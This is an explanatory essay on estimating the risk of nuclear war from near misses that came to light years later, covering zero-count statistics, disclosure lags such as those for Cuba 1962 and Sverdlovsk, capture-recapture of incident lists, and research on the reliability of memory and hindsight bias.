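# Using Retrospective Near-Miss Testimony to Estimate the Probability of Catastrophes

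## Near misses and the estimation of catastrophes that have not happened

Analysts usually base their first estimate of a disaster's probability on how often it has happened, as insurers do with house fires and aviation authorities do with crashes. This method fails for a catastrophe that has never occurred, such as a nuclear war between great powers, because the count is zero. One response is to study events that could have led to such a catastrophe, including false alarms, accidents with weapons, and crises that ended in a retreat. Many of these near misses became public only decades later, when a participant wrote a memoir or a government opened its files. Any estimate that draws on them therefore depends on how much weight such late evidence deserves.

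Nuclear weapons are the most familiar case. The United States bombed Hiroshima on August 6, 1945, killing around 140,000 people by the end of that year, and bombed Nagasaki three days later. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since. Xinhua's *Japan's Hiroshima marks 81st anniversary of atomic bombing* (2026) reports that Hiroshima held its anniversary ceremony in August 2026.

The 81 years without nuclear use are strong evidence against an annual risk as high as 10%, but they barely distinguish a risk of 1% from one of 0.1%. If the risk were 10% a year, the probability of going 81 years without nuclear use would be about 1 in 5,000. At 1% a year it would be 44%, and at 0.1% a year it would be 92%. For someone born today who lives 85 years, a 1% annual risk adds up to a 57% chance of nuclear use in their lifetime, while a 0.1% annual risk adds up to about 8%.

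### What a count of zero can support

Laplace's rule of succession gives a single best guess from a record like this one. Pierre-Simon Laplace introduced it in the eighteenth century, while discussing the chance that the sun will fail to rise tomorrow. If an event has not happened in N years, the rule puts the chance that it happens next year at 1/(N + 2). For 81 years, that is 1/83, or about 1.2%.

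Laplace's rule assumes that, before any data arrive, every yearly probability between 0 and 1 is equally likely. This has the same effect as adding two imaginary years to the record, one with a nuclear attack and one without. *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* (Sevilla and Erdil, 2022) explains that these imaginary years keep the estimate from falling to zero just because the event has not happened yet.

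The "rule of three" gives an upper limit on the risk of an event that has not yet occurred. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to fellow surgeons who were reporting operations with no complications. After n trials without the event, where n should be above 30, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval is 3/n. For 81 years, the limit is 3/81, or about 3.7% a year, and the true risk could be anywhere below it. The three comes from the chance of n quiet years in a row, which is (1 − p)ⁿ if the yearly probability is p. This chance falls to 5% when n × p is about 3, so a yearly risk above 3.7% would have made our 81 quiet years less than 5% likely.

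Both shortcuts are easy to misuse, and Laplace's rule has the more serious flaw. With N = 0, it gives a 50% chance of the event in the first year. The essay *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* points out that nobody had reason to believe this about nuclear war in 1950, and that the excess carries over into later years. It proposes adding a further number to the denominator, chosen to make the first-year chance plausible given other history, such as how often the two most powerful countries have gone to war. After 81 years without nuclear war, a first-year chance of 1 in 50 leads to an estimate of 1 in 131, or 0.8%, while a first-year chance of 1 in 500 leads to an estimate under 0.2%.

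Statisticians have several ways of expressing ignorance, and these give different estimates when the count is zero, so claiming no prior knowledge does not avoid the problem. The Jeffreys prior, a common alternative to Laplace's starting point, cuts the 1.2% in half. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) works through a medical case in which 167 patients received a new contrast agent for X-ray imaging and none had a serious reaction. The rule of three puts the risk at no more than 1.8%. Including what doctors already knew about the older agent gives an expected risk of 0.022%, about one-eightieth of that bound. The paper recommends being candid about prior knowledge instead of relying on a cautious-looking bound.

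The start date matters much less. Counting from 1955, when the United States and the Soviet Union both already had nuclear arsenals, raises the Laplace figure only from 1.2% to 1.4%.

Asking experts does not fill the gap either. In *Framing the Questions*, the national-security analyst James Scouras reviews a 2005 survey in which the office of US Senator Richard Lugar asked experts for the probability of a nuclear attack somewhere in the world within ten years. The 79 answers ranged from 0 to 100%. Forecasters with excellent track records also disagree. In March 2022, eight of them estimated the chance of dying in the following month from a Russian nuclear detonation over London, and the highest estimate was about four million times the lowest. The Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025), which recounts the episode, attributes part of the difficulty to missing data,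 since forecasters would need many instances of nuclear use and of near misses to calibrate their judgment.

### The teetering coin

Laplace's rule and the rule of three also treat all years without a catastrophe as equally risky, which they clearly were not. In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, the cryptographer Martin Hellman thinks the worst month of the 1962 Cuban missile crisis probably accounted for more than a tenth of the total risk over the 66 years he considers.

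Hellman compares each year to a coin toss in which heads means nuclear war and tails means none. Every toss so far has come up tails, and it is hard to work out how the coin is weighted from that alone. Someone who watched the tosses would have more to go on. If the coin dropped flat on tails every time, the observer would have extra reason to think it heavily weighted that way. If it sometimes wobbled on its edge before falling on tails, the observer would have reason to worry, even though the recorded results would be the same. Hellman describes 1962 as a toss in which the coin teetered on its edge. President Kennedy later put the odds of war at between one in three and even.

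The Concorde, a supersonic airliner, is a mechanical example of the same point. It had no fatal crashes until July 2000, which made it look safer than any ordinary aircraft. Then a tire burst on runway debris and ruptured a fuel tank, the leaking fuel caught fire, and the plane crashed. Concorde tires had already been failing at ten to a hundred times the rate of tires on slower aircraft, and more than 10% of those failures had pierced a fuel tank. Hellman thinks a proper risk analysis might have led to the fleet being grounded before the crash. He may be right, but he chose the example knowing how it ended. A fair test would include aircraft that had worrying partial failures but never crashed.

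### Rate, closeness and yearly risk

A near miss is an event in which some, but not all, of the steps to a catastrophe occurred. Turning near misses into a probability requires three quantities:

- The near-miss rate, λ (lambda), is the number of near misses per year, including those that nobody has disclosed.
- Closeness, c, is the probability that a near miss, once it had occurred, would have become the catastrophe.
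- The yearly risk, r, is the probability of the catastrophe in a given year. When λ and c are both small, r is roughly λ × c.

If a near miss happens every five years on average (λ = 0.2) and each has a 2% chance of becoming a catastrophe, the yearly risk is 0.2 × 0.02, or 0.4%. This formula works only if every route to the catastrophe passes through something recognizable as a near miss, so a deliberate attack with no warning would need a separate estimate.

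Because nobody observes r directly, a new disclosure can change its estimate only by changing the estimate of λ or c. Disclosing an incident that no one outside the government knew about adds to the count, and so raises the estimate of λ. New details about a known incident can change how close it appears to have come to catastrophe, and so change the estimate of c. For example, the Cuban missile crisis was already on every list when historians learned in 2002 of a crew member's report that a Soviet submarine captain had ordered a nuclear torpedo armed. The report made the crisis look closer to nuclear war but did not add an incident to the count.

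These two kinds of disclosure can have very different effects. The table uses invented numbers, starting from ten known near misses in 50 years.

| State of the record | λ (per year) | Average c | r (per year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten near misses, each with c = 2% | 0.20 | 2.0% | 0.40% |
| An eleventh comes to light, with c = 0.1% | 0.22 | 1.8% | 0.40% |
| One of the original ten turns out to have had c = 25% | 0.20 | 4.3% | 0.86% |

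The extra incident barely changes the estimated yearly risk, because a remote near miss raises the rate of near misses but lowers their average closeness to catastrophe. The revised incident more than doubles the estimate. A long list of minor scares can therefore change the estimate less than one well-supported account of a serious scare.

A long series of near misses is also somewhat reassuring, because it is evidence that the typical near miss was unlikely to end in catastrophe. If twenty near misses had each carried an even chance of catastrophe, the odds of escaping all twenty would be about one in a million. But people tend to take too much comfort from such escapes. *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making*, by the security writer Bruce Schneier (2015), quotes research by Catherine Tinsley, Robin Dillon and Matthew Cronin, who define near misses as events that had a real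 chance of ending in disaster and by luck did not. They found that people who interpret these events as disasters that did not occur underestimate the danger and make riskier decisions afterward.

### Four kinds of late evidence

According to Scouras, Cold War strategists worried most about a deliberate surprise attack, but evidence released gradually since then has revealed accidents, misunderstandings and false alarms that were arguably more likely to lead to nuclear use. This evidence comes in several forms, and it helps to ask who produced each one, when, and why.

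Memoirists usually write after leaving office, and they choose the subject, the timing and the details. Memoirs can contain things that no official would put in a file. Hellman, who is concerned about leaders' fitness to make nuclear decisions, quotes former British prime minister Tony Blair's admission in his memoirs that his daily drinking in office was "definitely at the outer limit." But memoirists also decide what to leave out, and they have reputations to protect.

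Declassified records are documents that officials wrote for one another, often close to the events, without expecting the public to read them. Others later decide whether to release them. The National Security Archive's *The 1983 War Scare Declassified and For Real* presents a once top-secret report on a period when Soviet leaders feared a surprise US nuclear attack. The Archive, a research group that seeks the release of government documents, obtained the report in 2015, 32 years after the scare, after filing formal requests. Such records avoid the problem of fading memory, but they preserve any misunderstandings their writers had.

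Official admissions come from organizations and serving officials, often because someone else has already published the story. Hellman cites a book reporting that General Mark Milley, then the most senior US military officer, acted in January 2021 to make sure President Trump could not start a nuclear war. A spokesman for Milley confirmed most of the account. Such an admission is valuable because the speaker has reason to stay silent, but the speaker also controls the wording and may concede only what is already known.

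In interviews and oral histories, the questioner sets the agenda, so a historian can press on points that a memoir would skip and put the same question to several people. The recollections that Hellman collects from the Cuban missile crisis show that hearing from only one participant would give a badly misleading idea of what the others believed. C. Douglas Dillon, one of Kennedy's advisers, said the group "didn't think there was any real risk of a nuclear exchange." McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, put the risk at 1 in 100. Kennedy's own estimate, at least one in three, is known secondhand through his speechwriter, Theodore Sorensen.

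Retrospective testimony consists of accounts that people give long after an event, such as memoirs, interviews and participants' admissions. Records from the time are mainly useful for checking these accounts.

### Weighing a report

Bayes' rule describes how far a piece of evidence should move a belief. It is simplest in terms of odds, where a probability of 1 in 5 becomes odds of 1 to 4:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

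The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Evidence with a ratio of 1 is useless because it is equally probable either way. The 81 years without nuclear use are only about twice as probable if the yearly risk is 0.1% than if it is 1%, a ratio of about 2, so they are weak evidence for the lower risk.

Winkler and colleagues give a medical example in which the newborn daughter of one of them tested positive for a rare metabolic disorder in an experimental screening program. About 1 baby in 250,000 has the disorder, so the odds before the test were roughly 1 to 250,000. The test detects nearly every true case, and they estimated that it wrongly flags about 1 healthy baby in 14,000. A positive result is therefore about 14,000 times as likely for a baby with the disorder as for one without it. Multiplying the earlier odds by 14,000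 gives odds of 14,000 to 250,000, or about 1 to 18, a probability of 5.3%. The baby was probably healthy despite testing positive on a very good test, because the disorder is so rare.

The false-positive rate in this example was itself estimated from zero events, as the program had screened about 13,000 babies without a false alarm. Using the rule-of-three upper bound for that rate would have put the child's probability of illness at 1.8%, about a third of the better figure. A cautious bound at one step can therefore make the final estimate less cautious. The same can happen with near misses, where a deliberately high estimate of how often witnesses exaggerate looks prudent but lowers the estimated risk of war.

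A witness's story can be assessed like a positive test result. How much we should believe it depends on how plausible the event was beforehand and on how much more likely the witness would be to tell the story if it were true than if it were false. An analyst also needs to know whether the public would have heard about such an event, how many others are still secret, how close the event came to catastrophe if the account is true, and how much it changes the estimated near-miss rate and therefore the estimated yearly risk. Our survival may also distort the whole record, because if one of these events had ended in the worst way, there might be nobody left to count it. Researchers call this problem the "anthropic shadow."

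## Which near misses become known, and when

A near miss enters the public record only if four things happen. Somebody has to notice that the event was dangerous, and somebody has to write it down or remember it. Then a government has to release the document, or the witness has to talk. Finally, a researcher has to find the account and understand what it describes.

The losses at these stages compound. Suppose participants notice 70% of near misses and record 60% of those, governments release half of the records, and researchers find half of the released records. The public would then learn of about one near miss in ten. These percentages are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. But an analyst who estimates the near-miss rate, λ, by counting known cases assumes that all four are 100%.

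### How incidents get lost

People easily overlook danger when it is routine. Eric Schlosser, a journalist who wrote a history of US nuclear weapons accidents, gives several examples in *Interview with Eric Schlosser* (Drollette, 2023). In one, the physicist Harold Agnew, who later directed the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, visited a NATO base in 1960 and saw handlers pull the arming wires out of an atomic bomb as they unloaded it from a plane. This started the bomb's arming sequence. Agnew was amazed, but Schlosser says some ground crews were very casual about such work.

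People who recognize the danger may still leave no record. A weapons designer told Schlosser about technicians at a Florida airbase who accidentally charged the unit that fires a bomb's detonators and were terrified that the bomb would go off. Schlosser cites this as one of many incidents that nobody reported. The person who knows most about a mistake is often the one who made it, and shame and worry about their career discourage them from reporting it. Civil aviation protects people who report their own errors for this reason. Many of the people who first told Schlosser about Cold War accidents were former missile officers who had moved on to other commands.

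Official definitions exclude more cases. The US Defense Department lists 32 serious nuclear weapons accidents between 1950 and 1980. Schlosser thinks 16 of them could not have caused a nuclear explosion, in some cases because the bomb contained no nuclear material. Yet a lightning strike on a nuclear missile would not meet the department's definition. Through a Freedom of Information Act request, Schlosser obtained a much longer department document that lists about 1,000 accidents and incidents from July 1957 to March 1967 alone. Many were trivial, but some were serious, and two leading safety engineers at Sandia, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, had never heard of many of them.

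Governments can also deny that an event happened. In January 1961, fuel tanks fell from a US fighter on alert at Lakenheath, an airbase in England, and the fuel caught fire. Flames engulfed the hydrogen bomb under the aircraft, and firefighters put them out before the bomb's explosives could detonate. According to Schlosser, the US and British governments denied the accident, and it is not among the official 32 accidents.

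At the last stage, demand for dramatic stories affects which near misses become known. Publishers and newspapers pay for research that might otherwise have no sponsor, and Schlosser says several large foundations have stopped funding work on nuclear weapons. But an alarm with minutes to spare sells better than a faulty switch found during an inspection, so the known near misses probably came closer to catastrophe, on average, than the unknown ones. An analyst who raises λ to allow for undisclosed incidents, and then assumes each came as close to catastrophe as the average famous one, will overstate the yearly risk.

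### Cuba: 29 years

In October 1962, American leaders knew that the Soviet Union had placed missiles in Cuba that could reach US cities, but not that it had also sent tactical nuclear weapons, which have a shorter range and are meant for use in battle. General Anatoly Gribkov, who had planned the Soviet deployment, revealed this in January 1992 at a conference in Havana for American, Soviet and Cuban veterans of the crisis.

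The National Security Archive (2013), which helped organize the conference, later published Soviet documents that account for 98 tactical warheads: 80 for cruise missiles, 12 for short-range rockets and 6 bombs for aircraft. The warheads left Cuba on December 1, 1962, more than a month after the most dangerous phase of the crisis had ended. US intelligence had photographed the rocket launchers but discounted the possibility that nuclear warheads for them were on the island. It also mistook the cruise missiles for conventional coastal defenses. Because no one in the US had noticed the danger, even full declassification of the US archives could not have revealed it.

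The timing owed a lot to the Soviet Union's dissolution only weeks earlier and to the crisis's thirtieth anniversary, which the conference marked, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's former defense secretary, was present. The Los Angeles Times' *Near Disaster in ’62 Missile Crisis Comes to Light* reported further disclosures from another Havana conference in October 2002.

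Some historians doubted Gribkov at first. In The New York Review of Books of May 28, 1992, Mark Kramer of Brown University objected that Gribkov had produced no documents, and that Soviet leaders had not yet placed such warheads even in Eastern Europe. Kramer was even more skeptical that commanders in Cuba could have fired the weapons without Moscow's approval. The historian Arthur Schlesinger Jr., who had attended the conference, replied that a researcher had since found a Soviet General Staff assessment in Moscow. The assessment allowed the commander in Cuba to use tactical nuclear weapons against an invasion if he could not reach the defense ministry.

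Later documents confirmed that the warheads were there, but it is still unclear whether Soviet commanders had the authority to use them. The Soviet defense minister never signed the draft order allowing commanders to fire on their own, although Gribkov and other veterans said they received this permission orally. On October 27, Moscow sent a cable forbidding any use without its approval. The documents don't establish the Council on Foreign Relations' claim that the commanders did not need permission. But the commanders could physically fire the warheads, and that alone makes the crisis look closer to nuclear war than it did before 1992.

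### Sverdlovsk: 13 years, and still denied

In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military biological weapons facility in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, and at least 68 people died. Soviet officials denied the accident for more than a decade, even though the deaths should have made it harder to hide than a near miss.

*U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001) traces how the story came out. In October 1979, a Russian-language newspaper in Frankfurt with links to Soviet émigrés published a brief report. US analysts then went back to satellite images from that spring and found roadblocks and decontamination trucks around the facility. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and some capable outsiders found this credible. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist whom the CIA had asked to review the evidence, called the explanation plausible in 1988 and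 told a Senate hearing in 1989 that the evidence supported it.

The cause became public after the Soviet government fell. Boris Yeltsin, the first president of post-Soviet Russia, had been the Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk in 1979. He told President George H. W. Bush in February 1992 that a military accident had caused the outbreak, and he said so publicly in an interview on May 27. He later told an interviewer that he had kept silent because nobody had asked him and he had believed that the work had stopped. Meselson's team reached the city in June and saw autopsy slides showing that the victims had inhaled the spores. The team later found that nearly all of the victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the facility. Meselson published the findings in November 1994.

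Even after this, a senior general in the Russian defense ministry again rejected the story in 1998, and CBS News reported that the military had never provided details.

The disclosure lag depends on what counts as disclosure. The first press report came after six months, Yeltsin's admission after almost 13 years, and the published scientific evidence after more than 15. Researchers who compare lags across incidents need to use the same milestone for each.

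### How complete is the record?

Scott Sagan, a political scientist, searched US archives, interviewed participants and requested documents. In *The limits of safety*, he describes bombers that crashed with thermonuclear weapons aboard and then vanished from the official histories. A reader commenting on *The chance of accidental nuclear war has been going down* (Wildeford, 2022) recalls that Sagan thought these cases were probably "just the tip of the iceberg," because they were so hard to find in the archives.

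Pavel Podvig, an expert on Russian nuclear forces, is more confident about the Soviet record. In *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (2025), he describes documents on Soviet accidents as "virtually nonexistent." Most of the information comes from memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories. Even so, he has fairly high confidence that the most serious incidents have come to light.

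These views conflict less than they appear to. Sagan studied a broad range of American safety failures, most of which were far from starting a war, while Podvig's claim covers only the worst Soviet incidents. Serious alarms also tend to have more witnesses than an accident in a storage depot, which might have only a handful. Podvig mentions a mistaken alert order in the mid-1970s that went to about thirty command centers, and anyone on duty there could have described it later.

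Podvig's case is weakest where it relies on the absence of reported accidents. He knows of none involving the Soviet Union's shorter-range nuclear weapons, and he notes that the semi-official history of the directorate that guarded them mentions none. But such a history would probably leave out accidents whether or not they had happened, so the omission has a likelihood ratio close to 1.

Podvig has better evidence in how the Soviet military operated. Its bombers did not fly patrols with nuclear weapons aboard, so it avoided accidents like the 1961 one in which a US bomber broke apart over North Carolina and dropped two hydrogen bombs. Schlosser told Drollette he would bet that there were a number of serious Soviet accidents, given the country's high rate of industrial accidents. That is a reasonable guess, but no documents support it either. Podvig accepts that some incidents may have gone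 unreported while the military was moving thousands of weapons between storage sites.

The gaps are much larger for other countries. The table compares Wildeford's list of ten accidental incidents with the 13 cases of near nuclear use in *Too Close for Comfort* (Lewis, Williams and colleagues, 2014), compiled for the London think tank Chatham House.

| Countries involved | Wildeford | Lewis and colleagues |
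|---|---|---|
| United States only | 6 | 3 |
| Soviet Union or Russia only | 3 | 5 |
| United States and Soviet Union | 1 | 1 |
| India and Pakistan | 0 | 2 |
| United Kingdom | 0 | 1 |
| Israel | 0 | 1 |
| China, France, North Korea | 0 | 0 |

The United States and Russia have had by far the most nuclear weapons, so they should account for most near misses. But the reader who cited Sagan finds it very surprising that Wildeford's list has six American cases and none from the seven smaller nuclear powers. *Accidental Nuclear War* (Conn, 2016) describes a similar timeline as very incomplete because it draws only on events the United States has declassified.

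Lewis and colleagues warn against treating a lack of known incidents in China and North Korea as a sign of safety. Even if China had experienced five near misses, each with a 5% chance of becoming public, there would be a 77% chance of hearing about none of them.

### Why danger can seem to decline

Even a country that eventually disclosed everything would have an incomplete record of recent years. Suppose near misses happen at a constant rate and half of them become public within 25 years. The simplest model of this is an exponential distribution, in which every incident that is still secret has the same chance of coming out each year (here about 2.7%). The share that is public after t years is then:

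share known = 1 − 2^(−t/25)

This gives 24% for incidents from 10 years ago and 67% for incidents from 40 years ago. The next table shows what a researcher would expect to see at the end of 2026 if ten near misses had happened in each decade.

| Decade | Actual near misses | Publicly known |
|---|---|---|
| 1967–1976 | 10 | 7.8 |
| 1977–1986 | 10 | 7.1 |
| 1987–1996 | 10 | 6.2 |
| 1997–2006 | 10 | 5.0 |
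| 2007–2016 | 10 | 3.4 |
| 2017–2026 | 10 | 1.3 |

Near misses seem to have become six times rarer, although their actual rate has not changed. Epidemiologists have the same problem. *Nowcasting Covid-19 statistics reported with delay* (2020), a study of Swedish data, describes how late reports of cases and deaths create the illusion of a downward trend. The missing reports soon arrive and correct the error in an epidemic, but this can take decades for nuclear near misses.

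Wildeford argued in May 2022 that the risk of accidental nuclear war had been falling, partly because none of the ten incidents on the list happened after 1995. A count starting in 1955 covers 40 years up to 1995 and 27 years after it. If near misses happened at a constant rate and became public immediately, the probability that all ten would fall in the first 40 years would be (40/67)¹⁰, or about 0.6%, so a constant rate would look very unlikely.

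Accounting for the disclosure lag raises the probability that all ten incidents would fall in the earlier period to about 8%. With a median lag of 25 years, the 27 recent years should yield only as many known incidents as 8 fully reported years, and the earlier 40 years as many as 28.6, so the probability is (28.6/36.6)¹⁰.

If disclosure were immediate, the pattern would be about 37 times as probable under a three-quarters fall in the rate after 1995 as under a constant rate. With the lag, it is only about 6 times as probable. The true figure is probably somewhere in between, because some incidents become public at once. The Russian news agency Interfax reported the 1995 alarm, the most recent on Wildeford's list, on the day it happened. If 30% of incidents become public immediately and the rest follow the 25-year pattern, the ratio is about 13. All of these ratios somewhat overstate the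 evidence for a decline, since 1995 is the dividing line only because the last known incident happened then.

So the record is still evidence of a decline, but much weaker evidence than the raw list suggests. Wildeford forecast about a 28% chance of another incident between 2022 and 2032, which corresponds to a rate of about 0.03 a year. If the true rate has been constant and the median lag is 25 years, the same ten incidents imply a rate of about 0.27 a year, about eight times as high.

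Wildeford also gives reasons that do not depend on counting incidents, including better warning technology and a fall in the number of nuclear weapons from over 63,000 in the 1980s to under 14,000. Another of his reasons, that politics became calmer after the Cold War, is weaker now. Podvig judged in February 2025 that hostility between the United States and Russia was more intense than at any time since the Cuban missile crisis.

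### Correcting for late reports

Insurers, epidemiologists and security analysts often have to estimate how many events have happened but not yet been reported. *Correcting for Reporting Delays in Cyber Incidents* (2022) describes the basic method, which is to divide the number of known events of a given age by the share that people normally report by that age. With the 25-year lag, two known near misses from 10 years ago give an estimated total of 2/0.24, or about eight. Six from 40 years ago give 6/0.67, or about nine, so the apparent drop from six to two almost disappears.

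If no near misses are known, dividing the count by the share reported still gives zero, so the rule of three is more useful. If the 27 years after 1995 are equivalent to only 8 fully reported years, the upper limit on the rate of near misses is 3/8, or about 0.38 a year. Without this correction, it would be 3/27, or about 0.11 a year.

Both calculations require knowing how long disclosure usually takes, which is hard to learn from incidents already disclosed. An analyst in 1985 could not have recorded a lag of more than 23 years for any event of 1962, and would have missed the tactical weapons in Cuba. *Best practices for estimating and reporting epidemiological delay distributions of infectious diseases* (2024) calls this problem right truncation and warns that ignoring it can make the average delay look too short. Researchers can adjust for it if they have enough data, but *Correcting for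 Reporting Delays in Cyber Incidents* notes that estimates of the longest delays rest on very few cases.

Disclosure delays also change over time, so the cyber study re-estimates them over rolling two-year windows. Nuclear historians have too few incidents to do that, and the delays they face depend on rare political events. The Soviet collapse revealed many secrets within a few years, but China's and Pakistan's may not come out on a similar schedule.

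The correction also covers only incidents that will eventually become known. If nobody wrote an incident down and the witnesses have died, it will never be counted.

### Estimating the total from overlapping lists

Capture-recapture is a way to estimate how many incidents appear on no list. Ecologists use it to count animals by catching, marking and releasing some, then seeing how many marked animals turn up in a second catch. Lists of incidents can take the place of the catches. If one list has 12 near misses, another has 10, and 6 appear on both, the estimated total is 12 × 10 / 6, or 20. Together the lists contain 16 different incidents, so about four are missing from both.

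The formula assumes that the lists are independent, meaning that an incident on the first list is no more or less likely than any other to be on the second. Dramatic incidents break this assumption because they attract every researcher. Suppose there have been 20 dramatic near misses and 20 dull ones, and each list includes 70% of the dramatic ones and 10% of the dull ones. Each list will then have 16 incidents, with 10 on both, and the formula will give a total of about 26 instead of 40.

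Lists that cover different places cause the opposite error. *Doubly robust capture-recapture methods for estimating population size* (2021) gives the example of two lists that each tend to capture people from a different region. If a list from US files and a list from Russian memoirs each had 12 incidents and shared only one, the formula would give a total of 144.

One fix is to apply the formula separately to groups of similar incidents, such as those from one country or those that were about equally dramatic. In the example with 40 near misses, this would in principle give the right answer, 20 of each kind, but it would usually fail in practice because the two lists would share only 0.2 dull incidents on average. Most of the time they would share none, and the formula would require dividing by zero.

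Another fix is to use three or more lists and model how they depend on one another. *Population Size Estimation with Many Lists and Heterogeneity* (2024) explains that this still requires an assumption about the most complex interaction among the lists, and that the assumption becomes harder to interpret with more lists.

*The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation* (2021) makes the more basic objection that every such method relies on an assumption that cannot be tested with the data. Models that fit the lists equally well can give very different totals. The paper advises against producing an estimate when there is no good reason to choose one assumption over another.

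That advice probably applies to nuclear near misses, because the compilers of the lists read one another's work. Lewis and colleagues cite books by both Sagan and Schlosser, and they thank Schlosser for reviewing their report, so an overlap between their list and his could reflect a shared source. The number of different incidents across all the lists is still a useful minimum for the true total, provided the accounts are accurate.

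## How far to believe a witness who speaks years later

Many of the incidents on these lists depend on what one or two people said decades later. Such a witness may be sincere but wrong, because memories of dramatic events change, or may remember accurately but shape the story for a purpose. An analyst has to allow for both possibilities when deciding how much an account should change the estimated risk.

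### Memories of shocking events

People often feel they remember a shocking moment exactly. In 1977, the psychologists Brown and Kulik called this "flashbulb memory" and proposed that the brain stores such moments almost like photographs. Later researchers tested the idea by collecting accounts soon after an event and asking the same people again years later.

*Flashbulb Memories as Narrative Tales* (Harsch, 2010) recounts a test that Harsch ran with the psychologist Ulric Neisser. Within 24 hours of the explosion of the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986, undergraduates at Emory University wrote down how they had heard the news. About two and a half years later, 44 of them answered the questions again, and only 11 remembered having done so before. Neisser and Harsch scored the match between the two accounts from 0 to 7, mainly on where the students were, who told them and what they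 were doing. The average score was 2.95. Three students scored 7, while 15 students scored 0 or 1, even though the scoring was lenient and gave partial credit for naming the wrong friend.

In interviews six months later, the students rated their confidence at 5.28 out of 7 on average. Their confidence correlated at most weakly with accuracy (0.29, not statistically significant) and more strongly with how well their two later accounts agreed (0.57). People seem to trust a memory they recall the same way each time, but they can recall a false memory consistently too.

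The interviewers then showed the students their own handwriting from 1986. Nobody who had given a wrong account recovered the original memory. One student had written about hearing the news at a travel agency and still could not recall being there. Another suggested that the 1986 version was wrong because he had written it in a rush. So when a retired officer insists that a logbook from the night of an incident is wrong, his certainty gives us little reason to doubt the logbook.

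The mistakes followed a pattern. The share of students who remembered learning of the explosion from television rose from 21% to 45%. Neisser and Harsch thought that many had kept a real memory of watching the coverage later and mistaken it for the moment they first heard the news. Another student doubted that his roommate had told him, because the roommate was hardly ever around that semester. A witness to a nuclear alarm could make the same errors by moving a detail from one night to another, or by remembering the usual procedure when the crew had departed from it. The second error would be serious because the departure may be what made the event a near miss.

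The longest study of this kind, *A Ten-Year Follow-Up of a Study of Memory for the Attack* (Hirst, Phelps and colleagues, 2015), surveyed people in several US cities between September 17 and 21, 2001, and again after about one, three and ten years. The 202 people who completed all four surveys answered six questions about their own experience of the September 11 attacks, such as where they were and whom they first spoke to. After one year, 63% of their answers matched the first survey, and after ten years about 60% still did. Almost everyone still had an answer to at least five of the six questions, and average confidence stayed above 4 out of 5. Among the 92 people who rated their confidence at ten years, confidence had almost no correlation with consistency (0.07).

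The survey also asked about the attack itself. The table gives average accuracy scores.

| Fact about the attack | First survey | 1 year | 3 years | 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of planes | 95% | 89% | 86% | 88% |
| Crash sites | 95% | 94% | 90% | 89% |
| President Bush's location | 90% | 60% | 85% | 83% |
| Names of the airlines | 88% | 75% | 59% | 56% |

People remembered the central facts of the event but lost the peripheral ones. The recovery in the third row followed Michael Moore's film *Fahrenheit 9/11*, which showed Bush receiving the news and came out three months before the third survey. Films and conversation could correct mistakes about public facts, but nothing corrected people's mistakes about where they had been standing. Pacific Standard's *We Don't Always Remember Public Tragedy Very Accurately* describes a student who first reported making breakfast when the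 news came. A year later the student remembered folding laundry in a dorm room, and still mentioned laundry in 2004 and 2011.

A former submariner who gets the date, the ships and the weather right may have learned them from books, so his accuracy on those points is weak evidence that he correctly remembers what he alone heard in the control room. Memories of feelings are even less reliable. Hirst and colleagues note that people can be quite inconsistent about how they felt, and dropping that question raised the ten-year score to 65%. Testimony that everyone was terrified therefore deserves less weight than testimony about what people did.

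Strong emotion may help explain the misplaced confidence. On September 12, 2001, 54 students at Duke University recorded how they had heard about the attacks and described a recent everyday event. *Confidence, Not Consistency, Characterizes Flashbulb Memories* (Talarico and Rubin, 2003) found that both memories deteriorated at the same rate over the following weeks, but the students lost confidence only in the everyday one. The students who had reacted most strongly were later the most confident in their memory of the attacks, but their accounts were no more consistent. Retelling does not seem to help either, since *Consistency of flashbulb memories of September 11 over long delay* found no benefit for people who reported going over the memory more often.

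All of these people were hearing news, whereas a witness to a near miss was usually doing a job. Neisser and Harsch argued that memories of hearing news are easy to misplace because nothing ties them to a fixed sequence of events. An officer working through a launch checklist has such a sequence and may remember better. But the students had to remember for ten years at most, while many accounts of nuclear near misses came out after thirty years or more.

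### Knowing how it ended

Everyone who describes a nuclear near miss knows that no nuclear war followed. In experiments first published in 1975, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff measured how knowing an outcome affects judgment. Students read a short description of an unfamiliar event, such as an 1814 war between Britain and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and estimated the probabilities of four possible outcomes (Fischhoff 2003, *Hindsight ≠ foresight*). Fischhoff told some students nothing about the result and told others that one of the four outcomes had occurred, whether or not it had.

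Students who did not know the result gave a British victory a 34% chance, while those who read that Britain had won gave it 57%. In all 24 such comparisons, students who were told an outcome rated it as more likely than those who were not, by 10.8 percentage points on average. When 80 other students tried to answer as they would have without knowing the result, the increase was still 9.2 points.

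People also misremember their own forecasts. Before President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked people how likely various events were, such as a meeting with Mao. Weeks or months later, the same people remembered their estimates as higher than they had been for events they believed had happened, and lower for events that had not.

In a near miss the catastrophe did not happen, so this bias should tend to make a witness remember it as less likely than it seemed at the time. The clues that an alarm was false will also look more obvious than they were, which is a reason for caution when someone says he knew all along. Fischhoff calculated that learning an outcome roughly doubled its odds in people's minds. By that measure, an adviser who thought during a crisis that the chance of war was one in three would later remember it as one in five. The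 real shift would probably be smaller, because the adviser already thought peace was likely, and likelier outcomes gained less in the experiments, where none started above 44%.

The effect is also less certain than its fame suggests. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online catalogue of replications, lists three attempts to repeat the work. One from 2021, with 890 participants, found a clear effect, but the other two, from 2024 and 2025, failed.

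It is reasonable to expect some hindsight bias in a witness, but not to correct for it with a precise number.

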